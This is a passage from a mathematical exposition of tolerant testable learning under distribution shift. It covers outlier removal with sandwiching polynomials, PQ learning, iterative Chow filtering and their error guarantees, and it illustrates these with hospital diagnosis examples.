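When the loop stops, every normalized polynomial has a mean square of at most 50/α on the kept test inputs. A polynomial with mean square 1 under D satisfies cᵀM̂c ≤ 1.1, so its mean square on the kept inputs is at most 55/α. Multiplying a polynomial by a constant scales both mean squares by the same factor, so for every polynomial of degree at most k, the mean square on the kept inputs is at most 55/α times the mean square under D. The stated bound of 200/α leaves ample room for sampling error.

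For the second property, let r be the share of D that the selector discards, and let e be the part of r that comes from step 2. In every round, the share of D that exceeds the threshold is at most α/10 of the share of test inputs that the round discards. A test input can be discarded only once. The rounds together therefore remove at most α/10 times P_D'[g(x) = 0] from D, and that probability is at most r + d_TV(D, D'). This gives

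r ≤ e + (α/10)·(r + d_TV(D, D')).

Since α is at most 1, solving for r yields

r ≤ (10/9)·e + (α/9)·d_TV(D, D').

We still need to bound e. If M̂ were exactly M, K(x) would be a sum of t squared polynomials, each with mean 1 under D, so its mean would be t. The 10% error in M̂ raises this mean to at most (10/9)·t. By Markov's inequality, K(x) exceeds B with probability at most (10/9)·t/B. With B = 4d^(3k)/ε and at least two measurements, this is at most about ε/10. The selector therefore discards at most (α/9)·d_TV(D, D') + ε/8 of D, plus sampling error, and this total is within the stated bound.

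This calculation for the extreme points differs from the published one. In their June 2024 version, Goel and colleagues bound the share of extreme points in the sample by 2ε/3, although the theorem allows only ε/2 in total. Their proof about the number of rounds also uses a stopping value of 100/α, while the loop stops at 50/α. The adjusted constants used here fix both slips.

### Why the loop ends

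Step 5 assumes that a suitable threshold exists. If none did, then for every τ, p*(x)² would exceed τ less than 10/α times as often on the remaining test inputs as on the training inputs, apart from sampling error. The mean of p*(x)² is the integral over all τ ≥ 0 of the share of inputs with p*(x)² > τ. Its mean on the remaining test inputs would therefore be less than 10/α times its mean on the training inputs, excluding those with p*(x)² > B. The proof bounds this training mean by about 2.2, from a factor of 10/9 for the error in M̂ and a factor of 2 for sampling. The test mean would then be at most about 22/α. But the loop continued because this mean was above 50/α, so a suitable threshold must exist.

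The same argument, applied only to values below the chosen τ, shows that p* has a mean square of at most about 22/α after the discard. Each round therefore more than halves the mean square of the polynomial that had the largest one. This does not yet limit the number of rounds, because a different polynomial may have the largest mean square in the next round.

Goel and colleagues limit the number of rounds with a potential function, a quantity that falls in every round. Let Φ be the sum of K(x) over the remaining test inputs, divided by N. This equals the sum of all t eigenvalues of W. Since K(x) is at least p*(x)² at every point, each round lowers Φ by at least as much as it lowers the mean square of p*. That drop is more than half the largest eigenvalue, which is at least the average eigenvalue, Φ/t. So each round multiplies Φ by at most 1 − 1/(2t).

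After step 2, Φ is at most B, because K(x) ≤ B at every remaining input. As long as the loop continues, Φ is above 50/α. The number of rounds is therefore at most

2t·ln(αB/50) + 1.

With 100 measurements, degree 2 and the parameters of the examples, this is about 306,000. The misplaced decimal points took one round.

The potential function bounds the number of rounds independently of N, the size of the test sample. Counting discarded inputs gives only a bound of N rounds, since each round discards at least one. The selector contains one polynomial and one threshold per round, so if the number of rounds could grow with N, the selector might fit the test sample without having either property on D' itself. Because the potential function's bound stays fixed as N grows, a large enough sample rules this out.

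### Mass on the decision boundary

Some harmful shifts leave every measurement in its normal range. Suppose a share θ of the test patients lies exactly on the boundary of the true halfspace f. The learned boundary is slightly off, so the classifier may misdiagnose all of them, even though none of their records looks unusual.

Sandwiching polynomials can be used to detect this group. Let G = p_up − p_down be the gap between the polynomials that enclose f, and let ν be its mean square under D. Arbitrarily close to a boundary point, f takes both values, +1 and −1. Since p_up is continuous and never below f, it is at least 1 at the boundary point. Similarly, p_down is at most −1 there, so G is at least 2. Dividing G by √ν gives a polynomial with mean square 1 under D whose square is at least 4/ν on the boundary, which is 40,000 for ν = 0.0001.

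The boundary patients alone contribute at least 4θ/ν to the mean square of this polynomial on the test inputs. Once θ exceeds about 12.5·ν/α, the mean square is above 50/α and the procedure has to discard some inputs. With ν = 0.0001 and α = 1, the threshold is about 0.125% of the patients. The procedure doesn't need access to f, G or the test labels, because the worst polynomial in step 3 has a mean square at least as large as that of the normalized gap.

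The first property also limits how many boundary points can remain. Let κ be the share of test points that lie on the boundary and survive removal. Then 4κ ≤ (200/α)·ν, so κ is at most 50·ν/α, or 0.5% in the example. If θ = 2%, the procedure discards at least three quarters of the boundary patients. Those it keeps can add at most half a percentage point to the classifier's error.

Such precision requires a polynomial of very high degree. For one Gaussian measurement and f(x) = sign(x), a polynomial of large degree k with mean square 1 has a squared value of at most about 0.8√k at x = 0. The normalized gap must have a squared value of at least 4/ν there, so k must be at least about 25/ν². For ν = 0.0001, this is 2.5 billion. The degree that Goel and colleagues use for halfspaces also grows as 1/ν², up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem shows how the resources required grow with the number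 of measurements, but it doesn't provide a practical algorithm for these settings.

Some rules on yes/no findings need far lower degrees. For the earlier rule that requires 30 positive findings, the sandwich of degree 10 has a gap only where the first ten findings are positive. If an extra share θ of the test patients have those ten findings positive and their remaining findings random, the worst polynomial of degree 10 is the normalized gap. It equals 32 on records where those ten findings are positive and 0 on all others, so its mean square on the test inputs is 1 + 1,023θ.

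If θ = 10%, the mean square is about 103, and the procedure discards all records whose first ten findings are positive. These records make up about 10.1% of the test set and 0.1% of D. If θ = 2%, the mean square is about 21, and the procedure keeps these records. To reach a smaller error, a learner can use the sandwich of degree 20, whose gap is nonzero only if the first twenty findings are positive. Only one in 1,024 of the extra patients meets that condition, so keeping the group is harmless at this precision.

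### An earlier procedure for few outliers

Outlier removal of this kind predates tolerant learning. In *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) applied it to training data corrupted by an adversary, who inspects the sample and replaces up to a fraction η of the examples, including their labels, with arbitrary ones. The goal is to estimate the true classifier's Chow parameters, which are the averages of its output multiplied by low-degree monomials. A few corrupted examples with huge values could ruin these averages.

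Their procedure also drops extreme points first, then finds the worst polynomial by computing a leading eigenvector, discards the points where that polynomial is too large, and repeats. They choose the threshold by comparing the data with a tail bound for D that they know in advance, along with approximate moments of D. Goel and colleagues instead compare the test inputs with a sample from D and need no formula.

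The older analysis works only if outliers are rare. It assumes that the data differ from a clean sample by at most about 3η, and it limits the number of rounds by showing that each round reduces this difference by at least a fixed amount. In TDS learning, the test distribution is arbitrary and may consist entirely of outliers. Goel and colleagues can drop the assumption because the potential function does not depend on the fraction of outliers.

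The bound on mean squares also differs. Diakonikolas and colleagues stop removing points only when no normalized polynomial has a mean square much above 1. The excess they must allow depends on how much a share η of D can contribute to a mean square. For Gaussian data and degree k, this is about η·(log 1/η)^k, and the resulting error in the average of the classifier's output times a normalized polynomial is about η·(log 1/η)^(k/2). With η = 1% and constants left out, that error is 2.1% at degree 1 but 98% at degree 6, where the estimate is worthless because such an average never exceeds 1 in absolute value. The older bound is therefore of no use for sandwiching polynomials, which need a higher degree as the target error shrinks, whereas the bound of 200/α is the same at every degree.

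At low degrees, the older procedure is more accurate. If outliers make up 1% of the data and mean squares may be 200 times too large, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the outliers' effect on an average only to √(0.01 × 200), or about 1.4, which is too weak to give any information about the Chow parameters. A learner that compares two polynomials can offset the factor of 200 by making their difference smaller under D, but a learner that estimates an average cannot.

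Results for intersections of ℓ halfspaces under this kind of noise show the same tradeoff between running time and error. The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues runs in polynomial time for any fixed ℓ, but Goel and colleagues put its error at about ℓ^(1/12)·η^(1/11), which is above 65% even at η = 1%. Goel and colleagues reach an error of 4η + ε with their own outlier removal, but the running time is then d raised to a power of about ℓ⁶/ε⁴.

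## How does the learner turn outlier removal into a guarantee?

The selector g determines which test points to keep but doesn't label them. Goel and colleagues label test points with the same classifier as the moment-matching learner, the sign of a low-degree polynomial fitted to the training labels. They use the selector only to decide whether that classifier is reliable on the test set.

There are two ways to turn outlier removal into a guarantee. The direct method works with arbitrary labels. The other method first builds a learner that can abstain on individual patients, and it guarantees a smaller error when the labels are realizable.

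### The direct method

Take a class with L2-sandwiching polynomials of degree k, and let ν be the mean square of their gap under D. The user chooses a tolerance θ and a margin ε. The learner sets α = 1 and works with a much smaller margin ε₀ = ε/5,203, which also serves as the limit on ν. (Goel and colleagues leave this constant unspecified. The value here makes the terms in the proof below add up to ε.)

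1. Run outlier removal at degree k with margin ε₀ to obtain the selector g.
2. Estimate the share of test inputs that g discards, to within ε₀. Reject if the estimate is above 2θ + 2ε₀.
3. Otherwise, accept, fit p̂ as in the moment-matching learner, and output h(x) = sign(p̂(x)).

Because the coefficients of p̂ are bounded, a good fit on the training sample is also a good fit on the training distribution. The classifier h labels every test patient, including those the selector discards. Goel and colleagues prove that this learner has tolerance θ and error O(λ) + 2θ + ε, where λ is the joint error and O(λ) means at most a constant times λ.

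Completeness follows from the earlier bound on the share of D' that the selector discards. With α = 1, this bound is

P_D'[g = 0] ≤ 2·d_TV(D, D') + ε₀/2.

If the distance is at most θ, the discarded share is at most 2θ + ε₀/2, so the estimate stays below the threshold and the learner accepts.

The learner must also accept some distant test sets. Goel and colleagues prove that it does for any D' under which no set is more than twice as likely as under D, such as the clinic that sees only half of the training population. A short calculation, not taken from a published source, shows why. The mean square of a normalized polynomial is at most about 1.1 under D, so it is at most about 2.2 under D'. The removal loop starts only when the mean square exceeds 50, so the selector discards only a negligible share of extreme points. The same reasoning works for likelihood ratios up to about 40.

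### Soundness: discarded points and kept points

When the learner accepts, its test error has two parts:

test error of h ≤ P_D'[g = 0] + P[h is wrong and g = 1].

The learner discards at most a 2θ + 3ε₀ share of the patients, because its estimate of that share was below the threshold and is accurate to within ε₀. The proof counts every discarded patient as misdiagnosed, so the guarantee includes a 2θ term.

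For the kept patients, let f be any function in the class, with training error a and test error b. For the function that defines the joint error, a + b = λ. The argument follows Goel and colleagues, but the explicit constants are not from a published source.

1. If h misdiagnoses a kept patient, then either f is wrong too or h and f disagree. The share of test patients on whom f is wrong is b.
2. Where h and f disagree, f and p̂ differ by at least 1. The share of test patients who are kept and on whom h and f disagree is therefore at most E_D'[(f − p̂)²·g].
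3. Since f lies between p_down and p_up, (f − p̂)² is at most 2(p_up − p_down)² + 2(p_down − p̂)². Both terms contain squares of polynomials of degree at most k, so outlier removal limits their means on the kept points to 200 times their means under D. The share in step 2 is thus at most 400ν + 400·E_D[(p_down − p̂)²].
4. The polynomial p_down fits the training labels with a mean squared error of at most 2ν + 8a, because it is close to f and each label on which f is wrong adds 4 to the squared difference. The least-squares fit p̂ does at most 2ν worse, including sampling error. Together these give E_D[(p_down − p̂)²] ≤ 12ν + 32a.

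The sum of all the parts is

test error of h ≤ b + 12,800·a + 2θ + 3ε₀ + 5,200ν.

Since ν is at most ε₀, the last two terms add up to at most ε. The first two are at most 12,800λ, which is the O(λ) in the theorem.

The guarantee weights a, the training half of the joint error, far more heavily than b, the test half. In the hospital example, one halfspace labels every local patient correctly and is wrong about 0.5% of the new patients, so a = 0 and b = 0.5%. With θ = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, the guaranteed error is 5.5%. If that halfspace were also wrong about 0.01% of the local patients, the term 12,800·a alone would be 128%, and the guarantee would be vacuous. A sharper calculation lowers the factor to about 800 when ν is very small. It adds root mean squares instead of doubling squares, and uses the fact that p̂ is the closest point to the labels in a convex set of polynomials. Even with this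 lower factor, an error of 0.01% on the local patients adds 8 percentage points to the guaranteed error.

### Two test sets

Let θ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, with realizable labels. The learner rejects if the selector discards noticeably more than 10% of the test records, and its guaranteed error is 11%.

In one test set, the selector discards 7% of the records, so the learner accepts. Even if the classifier misdiagnoses all the discarded patients, they add only 7% to the error, and the kept patients add at most 1%. The hospital can therefore count on an error of about 8% or less, which is a better bound than 11%. The discarded share is at most about twice the distance between D and D', so the distance is at least about 3.5% and may be above or below the tolerance of 5%.

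The selector discards 14% of another test set, and the learner rejects it. The distance must then be at least about 7%, so completeness does not require the learner to accept.

Estimating the discarded share to within ε₀, about 0.0002 percentage points here, would require roughly 700 billion test records. The hospital can instead estimate it to within 0.1 percentage points, which requires about 2.6 million records for 99% confidence, and reject the test set if the estimate is above 10.2%. If the hospital accepts, the discarded share is at most 10.3%, which leaves 0.7% for errors on the kept patients.

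### Abstaining on single patients

The second method goes through PQ learning, which Goldwasser and co-authors introduced in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). P and Q stand for the training and test distributions. A PQ learner receives labeled training examples and unlabeled test inputs, like a TDS learner, but it cannot reject the whole test set. It outputs a classifier h and a selector g, and abstains on a point x if g(x) = 0. With high probability, the output satisfies two conditions:

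- **Accuracy:** P[h is wrong and g = 1] ≤ γ under the test distribution.
- **Rejection rate:** P_D[g = 0] ≤ η.

The limit on the rejection rate must hold however far D' is from D. Without it, a learner could abstain on everything.

The conversion described earlier turns any PQ learner into a tolerant TDS learner with error γ + η + θ + ε, which rejects if the PQ learner abstains on noticeably more than η + θ of the test points. The proof has the same structure as for the direct method. If the distance between D and D' is at most θ, then

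P_D'[g = 0] ≤ P_D[g = 0] + θ ≤ η + θ,

so the TDS learner accepts. If it accepts, the PQ learner abstains on at most η + θ + ε of the test points. The classifier may be wrong on all of these and is wrong on at most γ of the others, which gives the stated error.

Here the tolerance counts toward the error only once, because a PQ learner must keep the share of D it discards below η. In the direct method, the selector may discard a share as large as the distance.

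Efficient PQ learners were hard to find. Goldwasser and co-authors rely on a subroutine for agnostic learning. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, need only a reliable learner, which handles one-sided noise, and they prove that reliable learning and PQ learning are equivalent. But reliable learning is also believed to be intractable for halfspaces when the training marginal is arbitrary. According to Goel and colleagues, every earlier PQ learner for halfspaces had a running time exponential in a power of the number of measurements, even for Gaussian training data.

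### Halfspaces with Gaussian training data

Goel and colleagues build a PQ learner for all halfspaces sign(w·x − τ) when the training marginal is Gaussian and the labels are realizable. Both γ and η equal ε. The learner first counts how often each label occurs in the training data.

**When both labels occur often enough**, the learner averages y·x over the training examples, where y is the label of x. This average points in the direction of w, because the part of x perpendicular to w is independent of the label and averages to zero. For a standard Gaussian, the average has length 2φ(τ), where φ is the Gaussian density. The learner rescales the average to length 1 to get ŵ and chooses the threshold τ̂ with the fewest training errors. It then abstains on the region where halfspaces very close to (ŵ, τ̂) disagree. As before, the classifier makes no errors outside this region, which has Gaussian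 probability at most ε.

The amount of training data the learner needs grows quickly with τ. With 100 measurements, the random error of the average has a length of about √(100/m) for m examples. To find the direction of w to within about 1%, the learner needs about 1.6 million examples when τ = 0 and about 13 billion when τ = 3.

When one label is extremely rare, the training data contain almost no information about w, so the learner outputs the common label for everyone. This label is wrong only for test patients beyond the unknown cut-off. To exclude them, the learner runs outlier removal with α = ε/2 and a degree k proportional to log(1/ε). With this α, the selector discards at most an ε fraction of D, even if D' has nothing in common with D.

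The selector limits the mean square of every polynomial of degree k, including (w·x)^k, although the learner doesn't know w. Under D, the mean of (w·x)^(2k) is the Gaussian moment 1·3·5·…·(2k − 1). By Markov's inequality, the share of test patients who are kept and lie beyond the cut-off is at most

(400/ε) · 1·3·5·…·(2k − 1) / τ^(2k).

With ε = 0.01 and τ = 10, degree 5 is enough, since 40,000 · 945/10¹⁰ is about 0.4%. This resolves the earlier case of halfspaces sign(w·x − 10) with unknown w. If every test patient has x₁ = 11, the selector discards the whole test set and the TDS learner rejects. If one record in a thousand has a misplaced decimal point, the selector discards little more than those records, and the learner accepts.

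The bound also shows how rare a label must be for this argument to work. Degree 10 brings the bound below 1% when τ = 6, but no degree brings it below 21% when τ = 5. With ε = 0.01, the argument therefore works if one training patient in a billion has the rare label, but not if one in 3.5 million does. This is why Goel and colleagues switch between the two cases at a power of ε instead of at ε itself.

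If the PQ learner uses a third of the margin for each of its two conditions, the conversion gives a tolerant learner with error θ + ε. For θ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this error is 6%, compared with 11% for the direct method. The tolerant learner rejects if its own selector discards 7% of the test records, because the distance between D and D' must then exceed 5%.

### Why arbitrary labels need the direct method

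Goel and colleagues also obtain a PQ learner from sandwiching polynomials in the agnostic setting. To keep the rejection rate below η for every D', they run outlier removal with α = η/2. Mean squares can then grow by a factor of 400/η, and the error of the fitted polynomial on the training labels grows with them. The resulting PQ learner has error O(λ/η) + ε. After conversion, the TDS learner's error is

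O(λ/η) + η + θ + 2ε.

A small η makes the first term large, and a large η adds to the error directly. Ignoring constants, the best choice is η = √λ, which makes the first two terms sum to 2√λ. For λ = 0.0001, the sum is 2%, or 200 times λ. The user would also have to know λ to choose η.

A better PQ learner could not avoid this, given the lower bound of order √λ that Goel and colleagues cite from *Beyond Perturbations*. The following example, which is not from a published source, shows where the bound comes from. Suppose subgroup A makes up 1% of the training population, and all test patients come from A. Every training patient is labeled healthy, but a hidden 1% of the patients in A are ill. The test labels are correct. The class contains one rule for each possible choice of the hidden patients.

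The correct rule disagrees with 0.01% of the training labels and with none of the test labels, so λ is at most 0.0001. The learner can't tell who the hidden patients are. If it keeps at least half of A and calls everyone healthy, it misdiagnoses at least 0.5% of the test patients, averaged over the possible choices of hidden patients, and any other labeling does worse. To do better, it would have to abstain on more than half of A, which is more than 0.5% of the training population. So γ or η must be at least 0.5%, which is √λ/2.

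A TDS learner can reject this test set, because its distance from D is 99%. The learner only has to accept test sets whose distance is at most θ. The direct method therefore sets α = 1, which lets the selector discard more of D as the distance grows. The factor of 200 for mean squares then stays constant, and the error stays proportional to λ. The earlier lower bound of Klivans and colleagues rules out any guarantee that grows much more slowly than λ.

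| | Direct method | Through PQ learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects if the discarded share exceeds about | 2θ | θ + η |
| Guaranteed error, realizable labels | 2θ + ε | θ + ε |
| Guaranteed error, arbitrary labels | O(λ) + 2θ + ε | O(√λ) + θ + ε, if λ is known |

### From a TDS learner back to a PQ learner

In 2026, Klivans and colleagues proved a converse for realizable labels. A TDS learner that works for every training marginal can be converted into a PQ learner, even if the TDS learner has no tolerance. If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier already has low test error, so the PQ learner never needs to abstain. The proof therefore mainly has to handle the case where the TDS learner rejects.

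Suppose the TDS learner uses m test inputs and accepts noticeably more often when they come from D than when they come from D'. If we start with m inputs from D and replace them one at a time with inputs from D', at least one replacement must cause at least 1/m of the total drop in acceptance probability. Fixing the other m − 1 inputs at suitable values then turns the learner into a weak test for a single input, which is slightly more likely to accept an input from D than one from D'.

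The PQ learner combines many such tests. It sends each record through up to about m²·log(1/ε) of them and groups records by how many they have passed, running the TDS learner again on each group. It stops dividing a group in any of three situations:

- The TDS learner accepts on the group. The PQ learner uses the classifier from that run.
- The group contains almost only test records. The PQ learner abstains.
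- The group contains almost only training records. The PQ learner outputs an arbitrary label, which affects few test records.

Combined with the conversion from PQ to TDS learning, this makes any such TDS learner tolerant, with error θ plus a constant times ε. The number of calls to the original learner is polynomial in m and 1/ε. But this doesn't help the moment-matching learners for Gaussian data, because the reduction runs the TDS learner on parts of the training distribution, and a part of a Gaussian is generally not Gaussian. The TDS learner doesn't have to handle every marginal, but its assumption about D must still hold when D is restricted to a part, as boundedness does.

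## Which classes and training distributions are covered, and at what cost?

The direct method works for any class with low-degree sandwiching polynomials under the training distribution D, but the degree differs greatly between classes. The table gives the running times of Goel and colleagues' tolerant TDS learners for d measurements, margin ε and a constant failure probability.

| Class | Training distribution | Running time |
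|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, realizable labels | Gaussian | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform on the hypercube | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform on the hypercube | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Arbitrary functions of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform on the hypercube | d^Õ(4^ℓ·ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform on the hypercube | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Boolean formulas of size s and depth b | Uniform on the hypercube | d^(√s·O(log(s/ε))^(5b/2)) |

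Õ(·) omits constant and logarithmic factors. A decision tree tests one finding at a time and assigns a label at the end of each path, and its size here is the number of paths. A Boolean formula combines findings with AND, OR and NOT, and its depth is the number of nested layers.

The first row comes from the PQ learner for halfspaces. The other rows allow arbitrary labels and come from the direct method. PQ learning with arbitrary labels takes longer, because a rejection rate of η requires sandwiching polynomials whose error is smaller by a factor of η. With η = ε, the exponent for halfspaces rises from about 1/ε² to about 1/ε⁴.

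### Why the degree sets the exponent

A polynomial of degree k in d measurements has one coefficient for each monomial, and the number of monomials is roughly d^k for fixed k. The learner fits all these coefficients to the training labels. Outlier removal also needs the moment matrix, which has one row and one column per monomial. The running time is therefore a power of d whose exponent grows in proportion to k.

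With 100 measurements and degree 4, there are 4,598,126 monomials. The moment matrix has about 2 × 10¹³ entries, or 170 terabytes at 8 bytes each. With N training inputs, the procedure estimates this matrix from a single block of √N. If a block has fewer inputs than there are monomials, some nonzero polynomial equals zero on the whole block, and the estimate of its mean square is useless. So N must be at least 4,598,126², or about 21 trillion patients. Even degree 2 requires at least 27 million. For a known distribution such as the Gaussian, one could compute the matrix from a formula without this many training inputs, but the matrix would be just as large.

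Degree 4 is enough for a decision tree with at most four questions on every path, because a polynomial of that degree equals the tree exactly. For a larger tree with s paths, we can stop after k questions and replace everything below with +1 to get p_up, or with −1 to get p_down. At most s/2 paths continue beyond that point, each patient reaches a given one with probability 2^(−k), and p_up and p_down differ by 2 there. The mean square of the gap between them is at most 2s/2^k, which explains the logarithm in the table. With 100 paths, ε = 0.1 and the constant 5,203 from the direct method, this gives k = 24, or about 10²³ monomials for 100 findings.

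Degree 4 is of little use for halfspaces with arbitrary labels. Under a Gaussian, a degree-4 polynomial with mean square 1 has a squared value of at most 1 + 1/2 + 3/8 = 1.875 at zero. The gap between sandwiching polynomials for sign(x) is at least 2 at zero, so the mean square of the gap is at least 4/1.875, or about 2.1. The constants −1 and +1 sandwich every classifier, and the mean square of their gap is only 4.

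These calculations are not from a published source, and the resources needed in practice are unknown. Neither Goel and colleagues nor Chandrasekaran and colleagues report experiments.

### Why L1 sandwiching matters

The square root of s in the last row of the table comes from L2 sandwiching, and it also appears for DNF formulas. A DNF formula joins s terms with OR, and each term joins findings with AND, as in the two-term formula "(fever and cough) or (rash and no vaccination)". The best known L2-sandwiching degree for these formulas grows roughly as √s, whereas the L1-sandwiching degree, which concerns the mean gap, grows only as a power of log s.

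The result of Chandrasekaran and colleagues that L1 sandwiching is enough for tolerant learning also covers PQ learning, and it assumes that D is hypercontractive. A distribution is A-hypercontractive, for a number A ≥ 1, if every polynomial p and every t ≥ 2 satisfy

E|p(x)|^t ≤ (A·t)^(t·deg p) · (E|p(x)|)^t,

and every single measurement has a finite average absolute value. For t = 2, the inequality says that the mean square of a polynomial of degree k is at most (2A)^(2k) times the square of its mean absolute value. Gaussians, all log-concave distributions and all distributions on the hypercube with independent findings satisfy the condition for some A.

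A can be large when a finding is rare. Suppose one patient in a million has a certain finding. The polynomial (1 + x₁)/2 equals 1 for these patients and 0 for everyone else, so its mean and its mean square are both 10⁻⁶. The inequality requires (2A)² ≥ 10⁶, so A is at least 500. Since the running time is polynomial in A^k, rare findings make the algorithm slow.

Hypercontractivity alone doesn't turn L1 sandwiching into L2 sandwiching. If the gap has mean μ, its mean square can be as large as (2A)^(2k)·μ², so μ would have to be well below (2A)^(−k) to guarantee a small mean square. But a smaller μ requires a higher degree k. For circuits, the known degree is a multiple of log(1/μ), and the multiple grows with the circuit's size. If the multiple is large, lowering μ makes (2A)^k grow faster than μ shrinks.

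### How the error transfers without squares

For this argument, let labels be 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1. Let h be the classifier learned from the training data, f the best rule for training and test together, and g the selector. On the kept test points, h and f disagree in two ways: h = 1 and f = 0, or h = 0 and f = 1. Since p_down ≤ f ≤ p_up, the share of test points that are kept and on which they disagree is at most

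E_D'[h·(1 − p_down)·g] + E_D'[(1 − h)·p_up·g].

Both 1 − p_down and p_up are nonnegative polynomials. Suppose the selector ensures that each of the two averages is at most R times the same average under D without g, for some R > 1. Under D, the two averages sum to at most the probability that h and f disagree plus the mean gap between p_down and p_up. No step squares a polynomial, so the argument only needs a bound on the mean gap.

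Each average is the mean of a classifier multiplied by a polynomial, which makes it a weighted sum of Chow parameters, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues call their procedure iterative Chow filtering. Earlier work on non-tolerant TDS learning required Chow parameters to match between D and D'. Iterative Chow filtering allows the averages on the kept test points to fall by any amount or rise by up to a factor of R.

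### Iterative Chow filtering

The procedure receives h, inputs from D and D', the degree k, the factor R, a small margin ε' and a bound β on mean squares. It divides the points into two regions, one where h = 1 and one where h = 0. For each region, it considers the polynomials of degree at most k whose mean square on the training inputs is at most 2β and whose mean absolute value in the region is at most about ε'/R. Averages over a region count points outside it as zero.

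1. Discard every test input at which one of its region's polynomials exceeds a large bound B in absolute value.
2. Find the region and the polynomial p* with the largest average over the remaining test inputs in that region.
3. Stop if this average is at most ε'.
4. Otherwise, choose the smallest threshold τ ≥ 0 for which the share of test inputs that remain, lie in the region and have absolute value of p* above τ is at least R times the corresponding training share, plus a small constant Δ.
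5. Discard those test inputs and return to step 2.

The selector combines all these rules. The outlier removal of Goel and colleagues has the same structure but does not use the classifier. It finds its worst polynomial by computing an eigenvector, whereas Chow filtering solves a convex optimization problem with constraints for every training input.

Hypercontractivity gives the bound β. The sandwiching polynomials have a mean of at most 2, so p_up and 1 − p_down have mean squares of at most 4·(2A)^(2k), and there is no need to bound their coefficients separately.

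Every round discards at least a fraction Δ of the test sample, so there are at most 1/Δ rounds. This bound doesn't depend on the sample size, but it can be very large. With 100 measurements, degree 2, R = 2 and the tolerant learner's settings for ε = 0.01, it is about 8 × 10¹⁵ rounds, even with A = 1. The bound for outlier removal in the earlier example was about 306,000. The actual number of rounds may be far smaller in both cases.

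### The tolerant learner and its guarantee

The tolerant learner first fits a polynomial to the training labels by minimizing the mean absolute error, and turns it into a classifier h whose training error is close to opt, the smallest in the class. It then runs Chow filtering and rejects if the selector discards a share of the test inputs of at least

R·θ/(R − 1) + ε/4.

The argument for this threshold is the same as for outlier removal. Each round discards at most 1/R times as much of D as of the test set. Up to a small margin, the total share r of D that the selector discards is therefore at most (r + d_TV(D, D'))/R, which gives

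r ≤ d_TV(D, D')/(R − 1).

If the distance is at most θ, the discarded share of the test set is at most θ/(R − 1) + θ = R·θ/(R − 1), plus the margin, and the learner accepts.

Let λ_train and λ_test be the training and test errors of f, so that λ = λ_train + λ_test. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that the learner has tolerance θ, for any θ below 1, and that upon acceptance its test error is at most

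λ_test + R·(λ_train + opt) + R·θ/(R − 1) + ε.

The degree k must be high enough that sandwiching polynomials with a mean gap of ε/(16R) exist. The running time is polynomial in (d + 1)^k, A^k, 1/ε and R/(R − 1) for a constant failure probability.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest setting R to the larger of 1 + √(θ/2) and 1 + ε/9, which gives an error of at most λ + opt + 4√θ + ε. When the first value is larger, the part of the bound that contains θ becomes θ + √(2θ). Raising R above 1 adds at most another √(2θ), because λ_train and opt are each at most 1, so the total is at most θ + 2√(2θ), which is below the 4√θ in the bound when θ is between 0 and 1.

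If R is close to 1, the procedure may discard many points for a harmless reason. Suppose θ = 0.02, so that R = 1.1, and the classifier flags 19% of the training patients and 21% of the new patients. Within the flagged group and within the rest, the measurements follow the same distributions as before. The distance is 0.02, and the flagged share has grown by a factor of 1.105. Ignoring sampling error, this factor exceeds R, so the procedure discards every flagged patient, or 21% of the test set, although the classifier is as accurate for them as before. The learner still accepts because its threshold is just above 22%. With R = 2, the procedure would discard almost nobody.

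The choice R = 2 also gives a useful guarantee when few training labels are wrong:

λ_test + 2·(λ_train + opt) + 2θ + ε.

The earlier halfspace is wrong about 0.01% of local patients and 0.5% of new patients. With θ = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, the explicit constants for the direct method gave a useless bound above 100%. Here the bound is about 5.5%, with 4% from 2θ, 1% from ε, and only about 0.54% from label errors. The suggested choice of R gives about 23.5%. That choice does better when label errors are large and the tolerated shift is tiny.

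### Which classes gain

The known L1-sandwiching degrees determine which classes the new learner can handle. In the table, ε is the mean gap. A polynomial threshold function labels a patient by the sign of a polynomial in the measurements. A circuit is like a Boolean formula but can reuse intermediate results.

| Class | Training distribution | L1-sandwiching degree |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits of size s and depth b | Uniform on the hypercube | O(log s)^O(b)·log(1/ε) |
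| Decision trees of halfspaces, size s and depth b | Gaussian, or uniform on the hypercube | Õ(b⁴s²/ε²) |
| Polynomial threshold functions of degree 2 | Gaussian | Õ(1/ε⁸) |
| Polynomial threshold functions of degree 2 | Uniform on the hypercube | Õ(1/ε⁹) |
| Polynomial threshold functions of degree q | Gaussian | ε^(−4q·7^q), times a factor depending on q |
| Arbitrary functions of ℓ halfspaces | Log-concave, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction | exp((log(log(ℓ)/ε))^O(ℓ)/ε⁴) |

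The clearest improvement is for DNF formulas. For constant error, Chandrasekaran and colleagues reduce the PQ running time from d^Õ(√s) to d^O(log² s), where s is the number of terms, and call theirs the first quasipolynomial-time algorithm for this problem. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors and use base-2 logarithms, the new exponent is smaller only for formulas with more than 65,536 terms.

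For degree-2 polynomial threshold functions on the hypercube, the earlier running time was exponential in d. The running time is now polynomial in d for any fixed error, but with a mean gap of 0.1, the exponent is a billion, ignoring constants.

Functions of a fixed number of halfspaces under log-concave distributions previously had no efficient PQ learner. The theorem of Goel and colleagues requires a bound on the coefficients of the sandwiching polynomials, and no such bound has been proven for the known polynomials for these functions. For single halfspaces under Gaussian data, the degree is still about 1/ε², but the error guarantee improves.

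### Rules that depend on few directions

Many rules depend on only a few combinations of the measurements. For example, a rule that flags patients when at least two of three risk scores are high depends on three combinations, even if each record has 100 measurements. A separate paper, *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, gives much lower sandwiching degrees for such rules if their decision boundary is smooth. A boundary is σ-smooth if, for every ρ, at most a share σρ of the training population lies within distance ρ of it.

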